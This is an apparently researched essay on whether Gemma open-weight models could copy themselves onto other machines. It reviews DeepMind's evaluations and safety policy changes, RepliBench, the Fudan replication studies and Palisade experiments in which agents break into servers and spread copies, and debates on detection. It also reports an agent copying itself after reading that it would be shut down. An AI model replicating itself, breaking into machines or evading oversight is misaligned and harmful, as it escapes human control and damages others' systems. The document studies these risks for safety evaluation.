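The argument is valid if the weaker model is no more capable than the stronger one at the dangerous task itself, but developers usually rank models by general benchmarks. The Gemma 2 report allows a check, because the Gemma Team ran the same tests on Gemma 2 27B and two Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the natural choice for the stronger model, beat Gemma on Chatbot Arena and passed three more self-proliferation milestones.

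The report's cybersecurity results mostly agree. In the first three tests below, an agent has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. In the other five, a model answers multiple-choice questions about vulnerabilities in code.

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 28/76 (37%) | 62/76 (82%) | 34/76 (45%) |
| DeepMind's own hacking challenges | 3/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 |
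| Challenge based on Hack the Box | 0/13 | 0/13 | 0/13 |
| PrimeVul | no score | 60% | 63% |
| PrimeVul Paired | no score | 51% | 50% |
| DiverseVul | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| SPI | 59% | 56% | 53% |
| SecretPatch | 74% | 67% | 72% |

The clearest result is on InterCode-CTF, where Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 28 more challenges than Gemma, far too many to be luck. Its lead on DeepMind's own challenges is much weaker evidence, since if the two models were equally good, Gemini would still lead by at least that much about one time in six.

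Gemma scored higher on two tests, PrimeVul and SecretPatch. Its lead on PrimeVul means little, because the Gemma Team describes all the models as close to chance there, as they were on DiverseVul and SPI. Its lead on SecretPatch matters more, since both models did much better than guessing and Gemma led by five points. The team doesn't give the number of SecretPatch questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the test would need about 650 questions for a five-point gap to be hard to explain by chance.

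The heuristic does worse with Ultra as the stronger model, a choice a developer could easily have made in early 2024. Ultra beat Gemma on SPI, SecretPatch and DeepMind's own hacking challenges, but Gemma solved six more InterCode challenges and passed six more self-proliferation milestones. A developer who tested only Ultra would have underestimated Gemma's ability to self-proliferate.

Persuasion results track a model's overall strength even less closely than hacking results do. In one experiment, models tried to get people to click a suspicious link. Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded 43 percent of participants, while the larger Ultra persuaded only 18 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro persuaded 36 percent and Gemma 34 percent. A heuristic that works for hacking may therefore fail for other dangers, and even for hacking, whether it works depends on which stronger model the developer picks.

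### What else the heuristic needs

Readers can't check the argument for Gemma 3 because the Gemma Team doesn't name the stronger model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a poor candidate because the team calls Gemma 3 27B comparable to it. Of the ten benchmarks the team uses to compare them, 1.5 Pro leads on seven, Gemma leads on two (both in mathematics), and they tie on one. Gemma leads on Chatbot Arena, 1338 to 1302.

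Gemini 2.0 Pro would be a better choice, since it beats Gemma 3 27B on all ten benchmarks. Another candidate is the larger model whose answers Gemma 3 was trained to imitate, which the team doesn't name either. The Gemma 3 report gives no self-proliferation results for any of these models, so readers can't use their scores as an upper limit on Gemma's.

The stronger model must also be below the danger threshold. Once it reaches that threshold, its results don't show whether a weaker model is safe, so a developer that relies on the heuristic will have to test its smaller open models directly. This matters more as the best models improve. *Gemini 2.5*, published a few months after *Gemma 3*, reported that no critical level had been reached, but the margins were shrinking. On tests of machine learning research, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than human experts on average, but in two cases its best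 attempt beat the best solution an expert had written.

Open weights add a third condition. If users can raise the weaker model's ability by an amount D, what has to stay below the threshold is W + D. Since W is no greater than S, it is enough to show that:

S + D < T

The stronger model must fall short of the danger level by more than users could improve the weaker one. A small lead over the weaker model isn't enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro led Gemma 2 by three milestones, so a user who gained four through training or a scaffold would have had a better agent than the Gemini agent DeepMind tested. *CLI-Universe* reports a 30-point improvement on command-line tasks, which suggests that such a gain is possible, at least for a model with little earlier agent training.

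Google DeepMind accepts in version 3.1 of its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than DeepMind puts into assessing them, and that evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it expects nobody to try much harder than it does. That exception doesn't help with self-proliferation, because DeepMind has no similar reason to expect that it would try harder than a criminal to build an agent that earns money and rents servers.

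### Autonomy in the Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's official policy covered self-proliferation when the company tested Gemma 2. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, six weeks before Gemma 2 came out. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set "critical capability levels", points at which a model may pose severe risks, in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

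The autonomy level nearly defined self-proliferation. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an Effective Altruism Forum critique that quotes the wording. The policy called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning.

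DeepMind probably removed this level in version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, about a month before Gemma 3. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the risks in that version as misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A few months later, the Gemini Team assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro against the policy in four areas: CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning research and deceptive alignment, which had replaced autonomy.

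This change would explain how the Gemma Team could skip self-proliferation tests for Gemma 3 and still claim to uphold the Framework's commitments. It also weakens the Gemma 4 claim about matching Gemini's evaluations, because even if DeepMind ran every Gemini test on Gemma 4, those tests may not have included the ten challenges.

Google DeepMind followed with version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which refers to that version, assesses the risk of cyberattacks by how much a model could reduce their cost, and considers how much extra harm an attacker could do with a model's help. Both measures concern misuse, whereas the Gemma 2 tests checked whether an agent could keep itself running.

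Version 3.1, from April 2026, has critical levels for CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research, but none for autonomy. The closest match is a new, lower kind of threshold, called a "tracked" level, for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

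This level suits Gemini better than Gemma. A Gemini agent that tried to escape from Google's servers would have to get past Google's monitoring. If someone downloads Gemma and tells it to spread, that person is its only overseer, so the agent has nobody to evade at first. It still has to open an account, pay for a server and keep a model running there, and no level in version 3.1 measures these abilities directly.

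DeepMind could reply that a model does no severe harm just by copying itself. DeepMind sets critical levels by working backwards from severe harm to the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it, and an agent that runs copies of itself would still have to use them to do harm. If the harm is a cyberattack, the cyber level may cover it. But if Kinniment and colleagues are right that a system's limits become much harder to estimate once it can spread, a developer has reason to track the ability to self-copy even if the other levels cover the worst uses.

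Version 3.1 also allows something like the Gemma 3 heuristic. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases. For a model behind the frontier, it may first look at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. Gemma 4 is probably behind the frontier, but such a check should flag its large gains on agent benchmarks.

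The Gemma 4 report doesn't mention any such check. The Gemma Team's citation for the Framework is the May 2024 announcement, which introduced the version with an autonomy level. The citation is probably a general reference to the policy, not a sign that DeepMind tested Gemma 4 against the 2024 list.

The policy also allows DeepMind to publish the weights of a model above a critical level if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. Several safeguards the policy lists for dangerous models, including monitoring, user verification and action against accounts, would then not apply to people running their own copies.

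## How much does the 2024 result say about open models in 2026?

DeepMind's 2024 result is very weak evidence about the open models available in 2026. Gemma has become far better at agent work since then, and other open models have copied themselves in laboratory tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model about the size of Gemma 2 27B broke into a test server and started a working copy of itself there. No outside group appears to have published a self-proliferation score for Gemma 3 or Gemma 4, so the evidence about those two generations is indirect.

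### Gemma 4 against Gemma 3

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compares the new models with Gemma 3 27B on two benchmarks for agents. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench Hard | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Tau2, airline | 39.0 | 31.0 | 52.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
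| Tau2, retail | 6.6 | 34.6 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Tau2, telecom | 3.1 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 54.4 | 43.0 | 69.3 |

Terminal Bench Hard consists of difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, in areas such as system administration and software engineering. Automatic tests check the finished work. The tasks resemble the middle of DeepMind's cloud-server challenge, where an agent has to install libraries, resolve version conflicts and get a program to run.

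In Tau2, the model plays a customer service agent and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. In the telecom part, the customer can also change settings on their own phone, so the agent has to talk them through the repair. An agent renting a server would need some of the same skills, such as collecting the right details and doing things in the right order. But the agent renting the server would be the customer, and the company might ask it for a name, a bank card or an identity document.

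Part of Gemma 4's gain may come from easier use of tools. It can write out its reasoning before it acts, in a mode that Gemma 3 lacks, and it has a built-in format for calling tools. Gemma 3 may have failed some tasks only because it wrote its calls incorrectly. Easier tool use would still help with self-proliferation, since an agent can't install anything if its commands don't run. Gemma 3 may have scored much better on the airline part by doing nothing, which would often be right if many of those customers ask for changes that the rules forbid.

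The Gemma Team gives no scores for Gemma 2 on either benchmark. Gemma 2 27B was worse at programming than Gemma 3 27B, so it would probably have scored 4 percent or less on Terminal Bench Hard, yet it passed 22 of DeepMind's 45 milestones. Many of the milestones are therefore probably much easier than the benchmark's tasks, and I expect Gemma 4 31B to pass well over 22.

It's unclear how many more challenges Gemma 4 would pass, because neither benchmark covers all of self-proliferation. The agent doesn't have to earn money, open an account for itself or move a model to another machine. It starts with a working computer and stops when the task is done, so the benchmarks don't test whether it could keep a server paid for and running. Gemma 4 could be excellent at the command line and still fail several challenges because it can't complete a sign-up form.

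Two other changes remove practical obstacles. The newer models have longer context windows than Gemma 2. On RULER, which tests how well a model works with long texts, Gemma 4 31B scores 96.4 percent at 128,000 tokens, compared with 66.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma Team also provides a compressed version of the 31B model that takes up 19.2 gigabytes instead of 64, which makes a copy quicker to move and cheaper to run.

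### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested newer models on skills much closer to DeepMind's challenges. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, its own benchmark for self-replication. RepliBench covers four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and keeping access to it. In some tasks the agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider, steps that Gemma's benchmarks leave out.

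The institute follows progress on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations and normally runs each task ten times per model. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute still considers models unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent that succeeded 60 percent of the time at each of four stages would get through all four in 13 percent of attempts. The five best models also had the most trouble with the later stages, replicating onto a machine and keeping access to it.

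Air and colleagues similarly criticize RepliBench for scoring the skills separately rather than in one continuous run. They mention that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task groups, but this was measured by pass@10, which requires only one success in ten tries. RepliBench therefore gives better evidence of a trend than of how close any model is to replicating.

The two models above 60 percent may not be open, but the UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap also holds for replication skills, open models would have reached the same level by about spring 2026.

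### The Fudan studies

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University made a much stronger claim about open models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told agents to replicate themselves and gave each ten tries. The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded nine times, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times. They counted a try as a success if a separate copy was running at the end and no longer depended on the original.

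In 2025, Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 models and reported that 11 could replicate, although they give the number as nine in the paper's closing discussion. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B did best, with seven successes out of ten. Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Every model that succeeded at least once had an average score above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability.

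These results look hard to square with Gemma's failure on all ten DeepMind challenges, but the Fudan tasks left out much of the work.

| | Fudan, 2024 | Fudan, 2025 | DeepMind's model-installation challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The machine the agent is already on | A separate container, standing in for a second machine | A rented Google cloud server |
| Access | Already available | Login details in the instructions | Agent authenticates itself; starting help unclear |
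| What the agent installs | Its own model and scaffold | Its own model and scaffold | Mistral 7B |
| Files | In the agent's own folder | In the agent's own folder, with some required packages missing from the list | Another developer's model |

In 2024 the Fudan team first ran the experiment between two computers on a local network and reported that it worked, but it collected its detailed results on a single machine. In 2025 the agent had to use its login details to request a container, which came with a suitable graphics processor. It then had to copy its files across, install what was missing and start both the model and the scaffold. The folder already contained a script for starting the model. Agents still failed in many ways. In one 2024 run, for example, the agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the server running its own model.

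Pan and colleagues list DeepMind's installation of natbot, the open-source web agent, as a separate challenge. They also describe a challenge where the agent has to write a simple worm, a self-spreading program, for undefended machines on the same network. The Fudan task combines the two installation jobs and also requires the agent to transfer its own files, but it includes nothing equivalent to writing the worm or earning money.

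Air and colleagues object that the Fudan agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the computing power, but argue that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities. They add that people increasingly give agents access to other computers, or leave login details where an agent might read them. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it supports the claim that models have crossed a "red line" less well, because an agent that needs somebody to give it a machine can't spread very far by itself.

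The reason DeepMind's agents did so badly is also disputed. The Fudan team thinks earlier evaluators failed to draw out what their models could do, since models that rank below Gemini on public leaderboards succeeded in the Fudan tests. The team's scaffold made the model plan three steps ahead and state what was still missing. But the Fudan task was also easier in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the scaffold.

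Gemma 2 27B could help answer this question, because both teams tested it. Pan and colleagues chart each model's success rate but don't discuss Gemma's in the text. They write that models may have been able to replicate as early as June 2024, and five of the models they tested came out that month: the three sizes of Gemma 2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. Presumably at least one of the five succeeded, most likely Qwen2 72B, because it is by far the largest and its context window is 16 times as long as Gemma's.

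### Replication that starts with a break-in

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tried to close the gap in the Fudan design. Their agents had to break into a server before they could copy anything to it. An attempt counted as a success if the copy on the new machine answered requests. Many attempts ended in refusals, which the researchers left out of their main figures.

| Open model | Successes, refusals excluded | Successes, all attempts |
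|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 9/47 (19%) | 9/124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0/25 (0%) | 0/26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 4/31 (13%) | 4/31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16/48 (33%) | 16/59 (27%) |

The last row is the most relevant to Gemma. Qwen3.6 27B has about as many parameters as Gemma 2 27B and ran on a single graphics processor, which costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. When it didn't refuse, its success rate was roughly 22 to 47 percent, allowing for sampling error. Even 22 percent would be far too high to treat failure as the normal result.

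This can change quickly. The two 35B models belong to successive generations, but only the newer one produced working copies. Closed models improved too, although they copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the attempts it didn't refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 percent.

Breaking into the server was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 attempts that it didn't refuse. It passed each of the eight steps at least once, but produced a working copy in only six attempts. This fits the British finding that models struggle most at the later stages of replication.

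In another test by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6 27B spread across four machines on three continents. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. If each copy had a 33 percent chance of success, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. The agent may have been lucky, it may have done better on these machines, or the researchers may have made earlier attempts they don't mention.

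The study has serious limitations. Air and colleagues built each server with one easy weakness and none of the usual defences, and they told the agent where to find it. Few machines on the internet have the graphics processors that a large model needs, and they think finding a vulnerable one is probably the main bottleneck. They did not test whether a copy could stay running for weeks, or whether an agent could pay for a server. But they also didn't train any model or tune the scaffolds for the task, so a determined user might do better.

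Researchers disagree about how easy such copying would be to notice. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects the hidden spread of current large models to be easy to detect because they need so much storage and computing power. Air and colleagues reply in effect that data centres move large models around all the time. Each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Hintze's argument seems strongest for an ordinary office server, where a sudden transfer of a hundred gigabytes would stand out. It is weaker for companies that run AI models, which also have most of the suitable machines.

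### Willingness

In all the main experiments, researchers told the agent to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute has no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In another test, Pan and colleagues told an agent only to keep the system running during an upgrade, and it copied itself to a new server. But the agent had also read that the old version would be shut down permanently, so the task strongly suggested this solution.

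Researchers can measure willingness separately from ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two simulated tools that would both complete its task, and warns it against using the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while the pressure rises, for example through a deadline. Self-proliferation is one of four subject areas. The highlighted models are all closed: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across the four areas, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79 percent of the time under pressure. Because the tools are simulated, this doesn't show whether Gemini could actually replicate.

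### What can we infer about Gemma 4?

The two 35B Qwen models got different results in the break-in test, so Gemma 4 31B may perform differently from Qwen3.6 27B, even though it is only slightly larger and dates from roughly the same period.

General tests of tool use also don't show whether a model can replicate. *AgentFloor* (2026) compares 16 open models with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. Gemma 4 26B did as well as GPT-5 overall, scoring 0.4 percentage points higher (90 percent confidence interval −4.0 to +5.1). On the hardest tasks, which require long plans under lasting constraints, GPT-5 was clearly better, though neither model was reliable. In the break-in test, GPT-5 produced no working copies in the 47 attempts that it didn't refuse. A model can therefore match GPT-5 at everyday tool use and still be unable to replicate. Gemma 4 31B may differ, since it scores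 36 percent on Terminal Bench Hard, compared with only 14 percent for the 26B model.

Only one published experiment on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 seems to concern self-replication, and it uses the term in another sense. Hintze asked language models to write a short program that trains a tiny new model, which must then reproduce the program's text so that the cycle can start again. Gemma 4 31B wrote one that worked for at least two generations. Gemma 3 27B did not, but Hintze gave it only one conversation and ran it in a compressed form that may have weakened it. Gemma 4 31B wrote its program in a sandbox. It did not copy itself, and it didn't need to obtain a machine or money.

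Developers are unlikely to fill the gap unprompted. Like DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have moved away from this kind of threshold. Air and colleagues point out that OpenAI's safety policy now treats self-replication as a research topic and no longer as a reason to delay a release, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the capability thresholds for one of its levels of safeguards. But an outside evaluator could test Gemma 4 directly. At full precision, the 31B model would just fit on the single 80-gigabyte processor that Qwen3.6 27B used.
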